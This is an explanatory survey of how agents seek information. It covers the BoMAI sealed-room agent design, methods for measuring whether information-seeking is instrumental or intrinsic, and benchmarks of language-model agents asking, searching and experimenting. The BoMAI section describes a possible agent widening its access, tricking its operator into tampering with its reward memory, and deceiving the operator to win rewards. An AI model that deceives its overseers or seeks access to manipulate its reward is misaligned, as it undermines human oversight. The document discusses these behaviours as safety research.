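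The design removes the assistant's reason to influence the shops' sales but leaves its reason to gather information, because better evidence still improves its forecast and therefore its reward. If the assistant can choose what to read or request access to more records, it could have a reason to widen its access.

### An agent that gains nothing outside the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) goes further with a theoretical agent called BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Its work is divided into episodes, and it tries to maximise its reward only for the current one. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

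BoMAI's rewards for an episode are fixed before its words can affect anything outside the room. So in the condition for testing a limit, g is zero for any power outside the room, and L is the reward the agent would have earned in the rest of the episode.

BoMAI also has to believe this, but it starts without an accurate picture of the world and plans with whichever model it currently finds most probable. In one possible model, its reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains. Under that model, tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory could be worthwhile. As long as nobody has altered the memory, that model fits the evidence as well as the true one.

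Cohen and colleagues penalise memory to make BoMAI reject dangerous models. They expect these models to need more memory than harmless ones, because a dangerous model has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, whereas a harmless one can do so afterwards. A model that needs ℓ memory cells during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is less than 1. With β = 1/2, ten extra cells reduce the weight about a thousandfold.

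They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers. This makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, because it has to consider an enormous number of models.
- Every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues offer only that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.
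- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The proof covers only what happens eventually. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that long before BoMAI understands the outside world well enough to make plans there, it will learn that opening the door stops its rewards.

BoMAI still seeks information, but like Mentee it does so only by handing control to a human mentor, though BoMAI hands it over for a whole episode. It never tries an unfamiliar action just to see what happens.

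Inside the room, BoMAI does have an instrumental reason to find out what convinces the operator, at least until operators become better judges of its answers. The operator rewards answers that convince him, even if they are wrong. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might deceive him, and suggest improving operators' judgment by having BoMAI argue against its own earlier proposals.

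## How can information-seeking be measured, and its motive identified?

An assistant may open an error log for several reasons, and the action looks the same to an observer in each case. The assistant may need the information for a goal, such as choosing the right repair, or it may value the information for its own sake, which is an inquiry drive. It may open logs out of habit, because its trainers rewarded it for doing so at the start of every task, or it may be following an instruction to check them.

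A single query can't distinguish between these explanations, but they predict different reactions from the agent when circumstances change. The table shows the pure cases, and a real agent may combine several.

| Reason for opening the log | The company ignores every repair | The assistant already knows what the log contains | Opening the log costs more | The company withdraws the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
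| Goal | Stops | Stops | Opens it less often | No change |
| Drive | Continues | Stops | Opens it less often | No change |
| Habit | Continues | Continues | No change | No change |
| Instruction | Continues | Continues | No change | Stops |

### Counting queries

The simplest measure is the number of queries an agent makes. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, paid people to judge whether job candidates had scored above or below a bar on a short test. Evaluators knew each candidate's gender and the share of each gender that had passed the bar. They could then buy up to five imperfect signals of the candidate's score at 5 cents each. They bought a median of two, and none in nearly a quarter of cases, while an ideal Bayesian would always have bought at least three. Evaluators who could choose how many signals to buy were wrong 25%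 of the time, compared with 16% for a group that had to look at all five.

Counting how often agents seek information doesn't show why some seek little. Coffman and colleagues asked evaluators for their probability estimates before they bought any signals, and found that those who then bought nothing had been more influenced by an irrelevant comparison between the men and the women in the pool. Some of them may have bought nothing because they already felt sure, rather than because they didn't care about the answer.

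A high count is just as ambiguous, since the agent in the tiger game had reason to listen more when its hearing was poor. A count therefore needs a benchmark calculated for the same signals, penalties for gathering information, and starting beliefs.

### Measuring bits

Information gain per query measures how much the agent learned from each query. The researcher asks for the agent's probabilities before and after a query, or calculates them, and works out how much its uncertainty fell. This detects repetition, since opening a file twice counts as two queries but yields new information only once. The probabilities may be unreliable, because the agent may not act on the ones it reports, and calculated ones assume that it drew every conclusion the evidence supports.

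Bits don't measure usefulness, as the second sales log showed, so a researcher can identify an assistant's motive by making it choose between more bits and a higher payoff. Suppose the assistant can open one of two files at the same price. The fault file shows whether the program or the data caused the error, which is 1 bit and raises the payoff by 0.5. The shop file shows which of eight equally likely shops sent its figures first, which is 3 bits but doesn't help with the repair. An assistant that wants only a correct report opens the fault file, and one that wants only bits opens the shop file. An assistant with both motives opens the shop file only if it values each bit at more than 0.25.

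Bits also put a ceiling on usefulness. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, proves that an agent that uses the next observation, and then no others, can gain at most

R_max / (1 − γ) × √(2 × IG)

Here R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a step can bring, γ is the discount factor, and IG is the information gain in natural units (1 bit is 0.69 of them). For a single decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, the same reasoning shows that the information can be worth at most √(2 × IG). At even odds, a log that is right three times in four yields 0.19 bits, so it can't be worth more than about 0.51. Its actual value is 0.25. An agent that knowingly gave up more than 0.51 for the log would need some reason other than its use in that decision.

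### Regret against an ideal agent

In the Bayesian version of regret, the comparison is with an ideal agent that starts with the right probabilities for the environments it might be in and plans perfectly from there. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, show that the total regret is a sum of the losses at each step:

regret = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( V*(s_t, h_t) − Q*(s_t, h_t, a_t) ) ]

Here, s_t is the agent's situation at step t, h_t is everything it has observed so far, and a_t is the action it takes. V* is the total reward the agent can expect if it acts ideally from then on, and Q* is the total it can expect if it takes a_t first and acts ideally afterwards.

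The breakdown lets a researcher trace a loss to a particular query that the agent made or failed to make. Suppose reading a perfect sales log lowers the assistant's payoff by 0.3. If the company always carries out the assistant's repair, not reading the log produces a regret of 0.2. If the company never carries it out, reading the log produces a regret of 0.3. An agent with a strong drive to seek information would show losses from reading the log needlessly, and rarely losses from failing to read it.

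An agent can have no regret and still not know which option is best. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, which is usually the best food nearby, though one time in ten a neighbouring bush is better. If the caterpillar gives little weight to later rewards, it should eat the weed and never check the bush. It then has no regret, even if the bush was better. Regret also depends on the starting probabilities of the ideal agent used for comparison, so an agent that reasons well from different probabilities can look as if it explores too much or too little.

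Lidayan and colleagues define the value of the information an agent has gathered as V*(s_t, h_t) − V*(s_t, h_0), where h_0 is the history at the start. Exploring an empty part of a maze adds value because it narrows the search, while watching a noisy TV lengthens the history without adding value.

By this definition, the value of a piece of news can be negative. The assistant that had two repairs to make and could use an old or a new script expected 1.3 successes. Learning that the new script works raises this to 2, a change of +0.7, and learning that it doesn't lowers it to 1.2, a change of −0.1. The average change is +0.3. A researcher should judge the decision to look by this average, since the assistant couldn't have known which news it would get.

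### Setting a price and changing the options

Measuring how much a subject will pay for information puts the information's value on the same scale as the payoff. Usually, the subject names the most it would pay, and then a price is drawn at random. If the price is below that maximum, the subject pays the price and gets the information. Otherwise, it pays nothing and doesn't get the information. This removes the incentive to name a low maximum in the hope of a bargain, because the maximum doesn't affect the price.

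An agent does best to name the highest price it would actually be willing to pay. If a log is worth 0.5 to the agent, naming 0.7 could make it pay 0.6, which is more than the log is worth to it, and naming 0.3 could make it miss the chance to buy the log for 0.4.

Because agents can't offer less than zero, mistakes can raise the average offer for information that is worth nothing to them. If a log is worth nothing to ten agents and one offers 0.5 by mistake, the average offer is 0.05, which could look like a small drive to seek information.

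A researcher can also change which actions the agent may take while keeping the log the same. In the sales example at even odds, a perfect log is worth 0.2 with all three actions allowed, 0.5 without the option of using the old figures, 0.1 without the option of repairing the data, and 0 if using the old figures is the only option. An assistant with only the goal should therefore offer these amounts for the log. The log yields 1 bit in all four cases, so an assistant that also has a drive worth 0.1 should offer 0.1 more in each.

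This pattern is hard to produce by accident, because the first ban raises the offer and the others lower it. An agent that lost interest as its options shrank wouldn't show it. But the agent must not infer anything from the ban itself. If it thinks the company forbade the data repair because the data are fine, the ban has already given it part of the answer. The researcher can prevent this by choosing the ban at random and telling the agent that the choice was random.

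### The usability test

The usability test changes only the chance that the answer can affect anything. When an agent may be overruled at random, the instrumental value of a signal is proportional to p, the implementation probability. A drive doesn't depend on p. The most the agent should pay is therefore

payment = p × v + d

where v is the value of the signal to an agent whose choice always takes effect, and d is what the agent would pay for the information for its own sake. The test has four steps:

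1. The researcher picks a decision for which v can be calculated, such as the choice between two repairs at even odds, where a perfect log is worth 0.5.
2. The researcher tells the agent p, but draws whether its choice will count only after it has bought or refused the log. An agent that knew the result of the draw would want the log only when its choice was going to count.
3. The agent names its maximum payment at several values of p, including 0 and 1. The signal and the way of setting the price stay the same throughout, and the values of p come in random order.
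4. The researcher plots the payments against p. The height of the line at p = 0 is d, and its rise between p = 0 and p = 1 is the instrumental part.

Suppose an agent pays 0.10 at p = 0, 0.35 at p = 0.5 and 0.60 at p = 1. Its drive is then worth 0.10 and the instrumental part is 0.50. This matches the calculated value, so the agent judges the log's usefulness correctly and pays a little extra for knowing the answer. Other results would point to other explanations:

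| Payment at p = 0 | Payment at p = 0.5 | Payment at p = 1 | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | A goal alone, with the log valued correctly |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | The same goal and a drive worth 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | A drive worth 0.10 and a log undervalued at 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | A drive or a habit, with no interest in using the log |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No drive, but disbelief that p is really 0 |

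The payment at p = 0.5 shows whether payment rises linearly with p. An agent that paid 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60 would be giving too little weight to a 50% chance, and a researcher who tested only the lowest and highest values of p would miss this.

Recording only whether the agent buys the log at one fixed price is a much weaker test. At a price of 0.30, the agent with the drive worth 0.10 and an agent with no drive that overvalues the log at 0.75 both start buying when p passes 0.4, so the test can't distinguish them. It also can't detect the drive at p = 0, because the agent would pay at most 0.10 and so wouldn't buy.

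### What else could explain the payments

An agent may misread its instructions or not believe them. If it is told that its choice will never count but suspects a one-in-five chance that it will, it pays 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 even without a drive. Payments at other values of p can help distinguish this from a drive. If the disbelief fades as p rises, the payments match the last row of the table, whereas a drive raises every payment by the same amount. The researcher can also ask the agent, before it names a payment, what will happen to its choice.

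The hope of using information later is harder to detect, because it raises every payment equally, as a drive does. An agent might buy the log at p = 0 because the same fault could return next month, when the agent's repair might count. The researcher has to rule this out by giving each trial an unrelated fault and erasing the agent's memory afterwards. Comparing agents that keep their memory with agents that don't would measure the effect. If the payment at p = 0 falls from 0.10 to 0.02 when the agent expects to forget, most of the original payment came from hope of later use.

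A researcher can detect a habit by changing the price or the information. An agent that opens every log out of habit will accept the highest price offered, even after the researcher raises it. At p = 0, an agent that values each bit at 0.10 should pay 0.10 for a perfect log, about 0.02 for one that is right three times in four, and nothing for one it has already read. An agent acting from habit would pay the same for all three.

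### Paying for information that has no use

The clearest human evidence comes from the p = 0 case. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) tested 80 people in two experiments. On each trial, a lottery paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. Participants could choose between two sets of five cards, which turned over one by one while they waited for the result. In the informative set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. The other set looked the same, but its colours were random.

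The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which came out of the winnings only if the participant won. Choosing it never changed the result, which everyone saw at the end anyway. A participant who paid 5 cents gave up a quarter of the expected winnings to find out a few seconds early.

In the first experiment, participants chose the informative set on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. They chose it less often as the price rose, which counts against a pure habit, but still chose it at every price. Their choices stayed steady over seven blocks of trials, so they weren't just buying information until they understood the game. In the second experiment, the cards turned over every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, and participants preferred the informative set somewhat more when it resolved their uncertainty faster.

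Bennett and colleagues then compared two models of each person's choices. One valued information only for its use, and the other added a penalty for every moment of uncertainty. The model with the penalty was the better fit for 37 of the 40 participants in the first experiment. But replacing the penalty with a bonus for information gives a model that predicts the same choices. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether people were seeking knowledge or escaping uncertainty, though Bennett and colleagues suggest that brain recordings might.

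Boredom is another possible explanation, since random cards are dull to watch. To keep people's attention on both sets, Bennett and colleagues sometimes required a quick button press in response to a card. They accept that this doesn't fully rule out boredom.

Another experiment in Melbourne tested whether having control changes how much people bid for information. Each of 39 participants chose one of three roulette wheels with equal chances of winning. The computer kept half of the choices and replaced the rest with another wheel. Participants then bid up to 5 points to see the result, with a win worth 50 points. They bid more when they had got the wheel they chose, although the result was useless to them in both cases. The difference was small and clear only when the chance of winning was 40% or 60%, where the result was most uncertain.

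This may be a problem for the usability test, which assumes that d is the same at every p. If control makes an agent more curious, d could rise from 0.05 at p = 0 to 0.10 at p = 1, and the measured instrumental part would be 0.55 instead of the true 0.50. However, the roulette players had control before they bid, while the usability test varies control over what happens afterwards. The researchers also left out four people who showed no interest in paying for information, so the experiment can't measure how common such a drive is.

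### A usability test on school choice

In *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, Artemov and Pan (2026) ran nearly the whole test with 180 participants. School A paid 30 Australian dollars. School B paid 40 or 10 with equal probability, and participants could pay to learn which amount it was. In one part of the experiment, participants knew their exact chance of being able to choose School A. If School A was unavailable, they went to School B regardless of what they had learned.

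The chance of admission therefore corresponds to p. Without information, School A is the better choice, since School B pays 25 on average. School B pays 40 half the time, and learning this adds 10, so the information is worth 5 to someone who is certain of a free choice between the schools. It is worth 2.50 at a 50% chance, 1.25 at 25%, and nothing at 0%. Participants chose the price at which they would stop buying the information from a list ranging from 0.20 to 6 dollars.

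Artemov and Pan use the payment at 0% as their measure of curiosity. About 17% of participants offered something. These people also tended to pay more in another part of the experiment, where the information could be useful and participants had to work out their own admission chances from the decisions of two simulated students. Each extra dollar offered at 0% was associated with paying about 44 cents more in that part.

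If the payment at 0% measured a drive that simply added to the instrumental value, that figure should have been close to a full dollar. The shortfall suggests that some offers at 0% were mistakes, or that the drive is weaker when the information has a use. People who offered more at 0% also made offers that were further from the calculated values overall, which fits either explanation.

On average, participants paid less for useful information than it was worth, while some paid for useless information. A single total would have mixed the two. Participants bought too much information in the early practice rounds, but this excess shrank as they gained experience.

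Artemov and Pan also traced the source of the errors. Participants who didn't know their place in the admission order erred mainly in calculating their chance of admission. Those who knew their place exactly or roughly also responded poorly to chances they had been given outright. Researchers measuring motive should therefore state p directly, because otherwise a failure to calculate it can look like a lack of interest in using the answer.

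### Identifying an epistemic action

In these experiments, information is a separate purchase. In a POMDP, one action can both gather information and make progress, so a researcher needs a way to divide its value. In *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs*, Wei does this by comparing an agent that will use what it observes with one that has to plan as if it will never observe anything again:

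Q(μ, a) = R(μ, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | μ, a) V(μ_{a,o})

Q_blind(μ, a) = R(μ, a) + γ V_blind(μ_a)

Here μ_a is the belief the agent would hold after action a if it observed nothing. Q_blind is the pragmatic value of the action, and Q − Q_blind is its epistemic value. Wei proves that this difference is never negative.

In the version of the tiger game where the agent can leave, a blind agent that listens has wasted 1 and then leaves, so the pragmatic value of listening is −1. The epistemic value depends on how many doors open:

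| Doors that open | Value of listening and then acting ideally | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 5.16 | −1 | 6.16 |
| One | 1.55 | −1 | 2.55 |
| None | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Leaving at once has a pragmatic value of 0, so an ideal agent listens only for the epistemic value. If an agent keeps listening when both doors are locked, the model gives it no reason to, and the researcher should look for something the model left out, whether a habit, a drive, or a use for the answer.

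Wei tested the method on three small grids. In one, the agent gets a blurred reading of its position wherever it goes, and every move has about the same epistemic value. In another, it has to visit three corners to find out which is the goal, so the moves that inform it are also the ones that might reach the goal. In either grid, an observer could infer little about the agent's motive from its behaviour alone.

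In the more revealing T-maze, the agent starts between two possible goals and can find out which is real only by moving away from both, to a square at the far end. Wei reports that the agent's first two moves towards that square have the same pragmatic value as the second-best action but much higher epistemic value, and counts them as purely epistemic.

On the first move, though, moving towards the informative square has an epistemic value of 4.5, only slightly more than the 4.1 for moving up, which leaves the agent where it is and gives it no information.

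A useless move can have a high epistemic value because Q assumes the agent will act ideally afterwards, so the move's value includes everything the agent can still learn later. If the agent in the tiger game could wait a turn without penalty, waiting would have an epistemic value of 5.16. One remedy is to make the comparison agent blind for only one step. Waiting then scores 0 and listening scores 1, which is the penalty for listening again. But Wei prefers to keep the comparison agent blind for longer, because in some environments no single observation reveals anything.

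Either version requires the researcher to know the agent's beliefs and rewards. The calculation gives an action's value to an ideal agent, but a real agent may take the same action for another reason.

### Comparing models of the same choices

*Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering* (Lidayan and Acerbi, 2025) observes that most of the information people could gather is useless to them, so people need some way to estimate its value. Its model applies the definition from *BAMDP Shaping* to people. It calculates how much each information-gathering action should raise later rewards, and assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the action with the highest value. Lidayan and Acerbi tested the model with a task in which some sources of information were more likely than others to lead to rewards.

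Lidayan and Acerbi report, in results they call preliminary, that their model seems to predict people's choices better than models based on an intrinsic motive to seek information. This doesn't contradict Bennett and colleagues, whose participants never had any useful information to choose. A person can have a small intrinsic drive to seek information and still respond mainly to usefulness when usefulness varies. If information-seeking were plotted against usefulness, that person's line would start low and rise steeply.

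Measurements need to allow for noise because occasional errors can look like a drive to seek information. Suppose an agent's chance of reading a log is 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), where x is the net gain from reading it. If reading a perfect log lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3 and its repair will never count, x is −0.3 and the agent reads the log about 5% of the time even with no drive. A drive that added 0.10 to x would raise this to about 12%. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes more than 200 trials of each kind.

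### Testing a language model

The experiments on paying for information all had human subjects, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the full usability test on a language-model agent. Some parts of the test would be easier with an agent than with people, because a researcher can run hundreds of trials cheaply and start each one with a fresh copy of the agent, which removes fatigue and any memory of earlier trials.

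Testing what a model will give up for information would be harder, because people want to keep their money but a model may not care about points. The researcher would first have to check that the model gives up points only for a reason, for example by offering it two options that differ only in points. The researcher could also have the agent give up something the task already makes scarce, such as the steps it has left to finish a repair.

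Habit is also likely to be a bigger problem, because developers often train agents to inspect files before acting. A payment at p = 0 would therefore be hard to interpret until the researcher had tested whether the agent would also pay for a log it had already read.

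## Do language-model agents gather the right information, and do they use it?

Tests of language-model agents have found failures both in gathering information and in using it. Some agents ask questions whose answers they could already work out, or search when the benefit doesn't justify it. Others find exactly what they need and then don't use it. A benchmark that scores only final answers can't separate these problems, so the most useful studies measure what an agent learned separately from what it did next.

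Most of the results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may not share their weaknesses. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of small games without instructions, so an agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. Frontier models scored below 1% at the release in March 2026, but that result doesn't show how well later models explore.

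### Better questions without better play

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) measured asking and acting separately in a cooperative version of Battleship. A captain has 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. The captain can also ask a teammate who sees the whole board up to 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether any ship touches the top row. Forty-two people played 126 games. Three models then played the same 18 boards three times each: GPT-4o (released in May 2024), Llama-4-Scout (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-5 was the teammate in all the models' games, so every model captain got answers of similar quality.

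Grand and colleagues also built a program that helps the captain choose a question:

1. The program keeps a sample of possible boards that fit the shots so far, and gives more weight to those that fit the teammate's answers.
2. The language model proposes up to ten questions.
3. The model translates each question into a short piece of code, which answers it for every board in the sample. The weighted share of boards that give a yes is y.
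4. The program calculates each question's expected information gain, allowing for a probability ε that the teammate's answer is wrong: H(ε + (1 − 2ε)y) − H(ε).
5. The captain asks the question with the highest gain.

At ε = 0.1, the value Grand and colleagues used, a question yields the most information, 0.53 bits, when the answer is yes on half of the boards. It yields 0.21 bits when the answer is yes on only one board in ten, and no information when the captain could already work out the answer.

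Without this help, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's yielded no information. The program cut these shares to 0.2% and 1.2%, and raised the average information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question. But the two models hardly played any better, with targeting scores rising by less than 0.03. These scores run from 0 to 1 and reward a captain for hitting many ship squares with few misses.

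The models improved a great deal once programs also chose the shots and decided when to ask. The shooting program fires at the square most likely to contain a ship, given the weighted sample of boards. With all three programs, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782, while GPT-5 scored 0.716 without any of them. Llama-4-Scout beat the human players in 8% of comparisons on the same board without the programs and 82% with them.

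The weaker models could therefore get enough information to play well, but they couldn't turn the answers into good shots. An agent gains much less from a question if it doesn't update its beliefs correctly or then chooses badly. GPT-5 gained little from the programs for questions and shots, which suggests it already chose both fairly well.

The third program asks a question when 0.95 times the best shot's expected chance of hitting after an answer is higher than the best shot's chance now. If the chance is 0.40 now and would be 0.45 after an answer, the program asks, because 0.95 × 0.45 is about 0.43. If the chance would rise only to 0.42, it shoots. When Llama-4-Scout made this decision itself, it tended to use all its questions at the start, whereas the program spread them out over the game.

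People and GPT-5 asked only about eight of the 15 questions they were allowed. Asking a question didn't use up a shot, so by Good's theorem a captain who cared only about the score had no reason to leave questions unasked. The human players may also have cared about their time. Pairs of people who asked more questions tended to score higher.

The answers that agents receive can also be wrong. When 15 models took the teammate's role and answered questions that people had asked, GPT-4o was right on 73% of the questions that depended only on the board and 60% of those that depended on the earlier conversation. People were right about 92% of the time on both. Reasoning and writing code to work out the answer raised the models' accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points.

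### Responding to a price

The Battleship captains could ask a limited number of questions without penalty. Dong and colleagues instead charged for each question and varied the price. They tested their rule, which asks only when a question is worth more than its price, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. In the alternative methods, the model asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until it reported a set level of confidence. Dong and colleagues tried nine settings for these alternatives and held their rule to a demanding standard by comparing it with whichever setting did best at each price.

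The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in a mixture of the animal-guessing and medical games, after subtracting the price of its questions.

| Price per question | Value-of-information rule | Best rival | What the best rival did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
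| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

The rule did best at the three lowest prices and lost at the two highest. At a price of 0.20, the agent would have done better by never asking. An agent with accurate probabilities wouldn't expect to lose by following this rule, since it could always commit without asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The rule looks only one question ahead, but that alone would tend to make an agent ask too few questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, and errors about diseases distort the calculation more because the stakes are higher. They report that the rule matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 comparisons across all their tasks and prices.

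In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied what a model needs to know to decide sensibly whether to gather information when doing so reduces its reward. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model from April 2025. In their simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The model can commit to a box immediately or check boxes first, but each check multiplies its eventual reward by a discount factor. If the boxes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.8, checking until the model is certain earns 0.72 on average, compared with 0.5 for an immediate guess. With a discount factor of 0.5, checking first earns at most 0.4 on average, so the model should guess immediately.

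| What the model had | Followed the best policy | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the probabilities nor time to reason | 11% | 0.441 |
| Time to reason | 23% | 0.476 |
| The probabilities | 20% | 0.436 |
| The probabilities and time to reason | 94% | 0.625 |

The best policy earned 0.649. Without the probabilities, a model can't be expected to follow that policy, so the low scores in the top two rows are weak evidence of how well it reasons. The bottom two rows show that a small model can do the calculation if it reasons before it acts.

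(Ding and colleagues state the best policy as committing when the likeliest box is more probable than the discount, and otherwise checking. With three boxes this is only approximately right. At the probabilities above and a discount of 0.55, it says to check, which is worth 0.44, although a guess is worth 0.5.)

Outside such games, the agent isn't given the probabilities. In another of the tasks, the model could search before answering a factual question, which again discounted its reward. It was right 23% of the time if it never searched and 58% if it always did. If searching halves the reward, a search is worth about 0.29, so the model should search only if its chance of already knowing the answer is lower than that. But Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues cut the gap to 3 points with a simple correction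 and gave the model the corrected figure. Its searches then followed the discount more closely, although its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

Training a model on rewards that shrank with each test or run didn't produce the same flexibility. In a task with data files of unknown format, the model could test one feature of the format at a time, or guess the format from the file's name and run its code. Ding and colleagues varied how much each test and each run reduced the reward, and trained the model with reinforcement learning. Whatever the reductions were, the trained model still tested something before it first ran any code, as an agent acting from habit would. When a separate program supplied the probability of each format, the model sometimes ran its code first, and did so less often as running code reduced the reward more relative to testing. Its average reward rose from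 0.259 to 0.268.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent can ask good questions and still stop asking at the wrong time. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained models only to decide when to stop. In their medical task, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, the trained model decides when to end the conversation, and another model makes the diagnosis.

The training examples come in pairs. Liu and colleagues look for a point in a conversation where one question and its answer raise the diagnosing model's success rate by at least 50%, and label that point "terminate". They then replace the last question with one that leaves the success rate below 30%, and label the result "continue". The two conversations are otherwise identical, so the model can't learn to stop merely because a conversation is long or the last answer sounded confident. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each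 label, and the model learns from these too.

Liu and colleagues report that untrained models stopped at poor times, and that models trained with their method gathered information more efficiently and succeeded more often than models fine-tuned with other methods. One of their measures compares each model with a rule that stops every conversation after that model's average number of questions. A model can beat this rule only by asking more questions in the cases that need them, so the measure distinguishes good timing from asking more questions overall.

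Sometimes an agent has to choose its sources before it can see what any of them contains. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this problem for agents with many tools. A language model ranks the tools by how relevant they look, and a small trained program decides how many to select from the top of the list. In the main version, the payoff is 1 if the agent gets every tool the task requires and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for the tools selected.

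Suppose a refund requires both the customer's record and the order's record, and using the tool that retrieves each one carries a penalty of 0.12. After penalties, the customer's record alone is worth −0.12, but the two together are worth 0.76. An agent that valued one tool at a time would use neither, just as an agent that valued one listen at a time would leave the tiger game. Feng and colleagues therefore train their program to compare stopping now with using the best longer list of tools.

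They also prove that relevance scores alone can't determine which tools to buy when prices differ. For example, if each tool contributes separately, a tool that adds 0.6 in value at a price of 0.75 isn't worth buying, while one that adds 0.3 at a price of 0.25 is. In a test on customer-service tasks, their program cut the average number of read-only tools from 7 to 4.4, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. At a price of 0.12 per tool, this would save about 0.31 per task.

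Another way to judge whether an agent stops searching at the right time is to look at the evidence it has when it answers. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the evidence at each turn one point if it is clear and another if it is sufficient to answer the question. They define an ideal agent as one that answers if and only if the evidence scores 2. An agent that answers at 0 is overconfident, and one that keeps searching at 2 is overcautious.

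Shao and colleagues had human experts annotate 190 records of search agents at work, then used language models to apply the same scheme to 28,493 more. They found that agents trained by reinforcement learning were good at gathering evidence but weaker at reasoning from it, which the accuracy of final answers had not shown.

The benchmark does not account for how much each search reduces an agent's payoff. If another search would reduce the payoff by more than it is likely to add, the agent should answer with partial evidence, but the benchmark would count that as a mistake. It is a fair test of an agent that can search freely, but it could mislead if applied to one on a tight budget.

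### Experiments that agents leave out

Asking and searching work only if someone else has the answer. If an agent's own tools are faulty, it may have to run an experiment to discover the fault. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) built tasks with hidden faults of this kind, such as a robot arm whose controller shifts every movement by the same amount. A few trial movements would reveal the shift.

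Their method, InfoSeeker, prompts a language model to look for gaps in its understanding and test them before making or revising a plan. Fang and Ke compared it with four earlier planning methods, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Each agent could take at most 100 steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Hidden problem | Gemini 2.0 Flash, best earlier method | Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best earlier method | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker |
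| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm controller shifts every movement | 6 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
| Robot's controls are reversed | 18 | 46 | 8 | 44 |
| Paint container is dirty | 60 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Paint tubes have wrong labels | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| Unknown inventory, one stack of blocks | 22 | 62 | 20 | 34 |
| Unknown inventory, several stacks | 36 | 34 | 50 | 26 |

Fang and Ke highlight a gain of 74 percentage points, but that figure matches only the result for the robot arm with Gemini. The average gain over the best earlier method across the six rows is 28 points for Gemini and 11 for GPT-4o. InfoSeeker did worse on the task with several stacks of blocks. That task needs a longer plan, so extra tests may have used up steps that the agent needed.

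All the methods allowed the same movements, so the earlier agents were free to run these tests. Instead, they reacted to failures as they happened, without deliberately looking for the cause. A company that forbids its assistant to experiment may therefore see little change if the assistant wasn't already experimenting.

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested newer models in a grid game. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 squares around it. It can use energy to see further for one step or to reveal hidden squares nearby. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all released between August and December 2025, won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the model and the size of the grid. Qwen3-235B, from April 2025, won at most 2%. Each figure comes from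 50 games, so a ten-point gap between two models could easily be chance.

The four stronger models did most of their looking in the first few steps and then mainly moved. What they saw at the start could soon be out of date, because hazards spread, conditions shifted every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game could move the agent to another square. That is a reason to look again later, but every look used energy, so this pattern doesn't prove that the agents looked too little.

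### Ignoring an answer in plain sight

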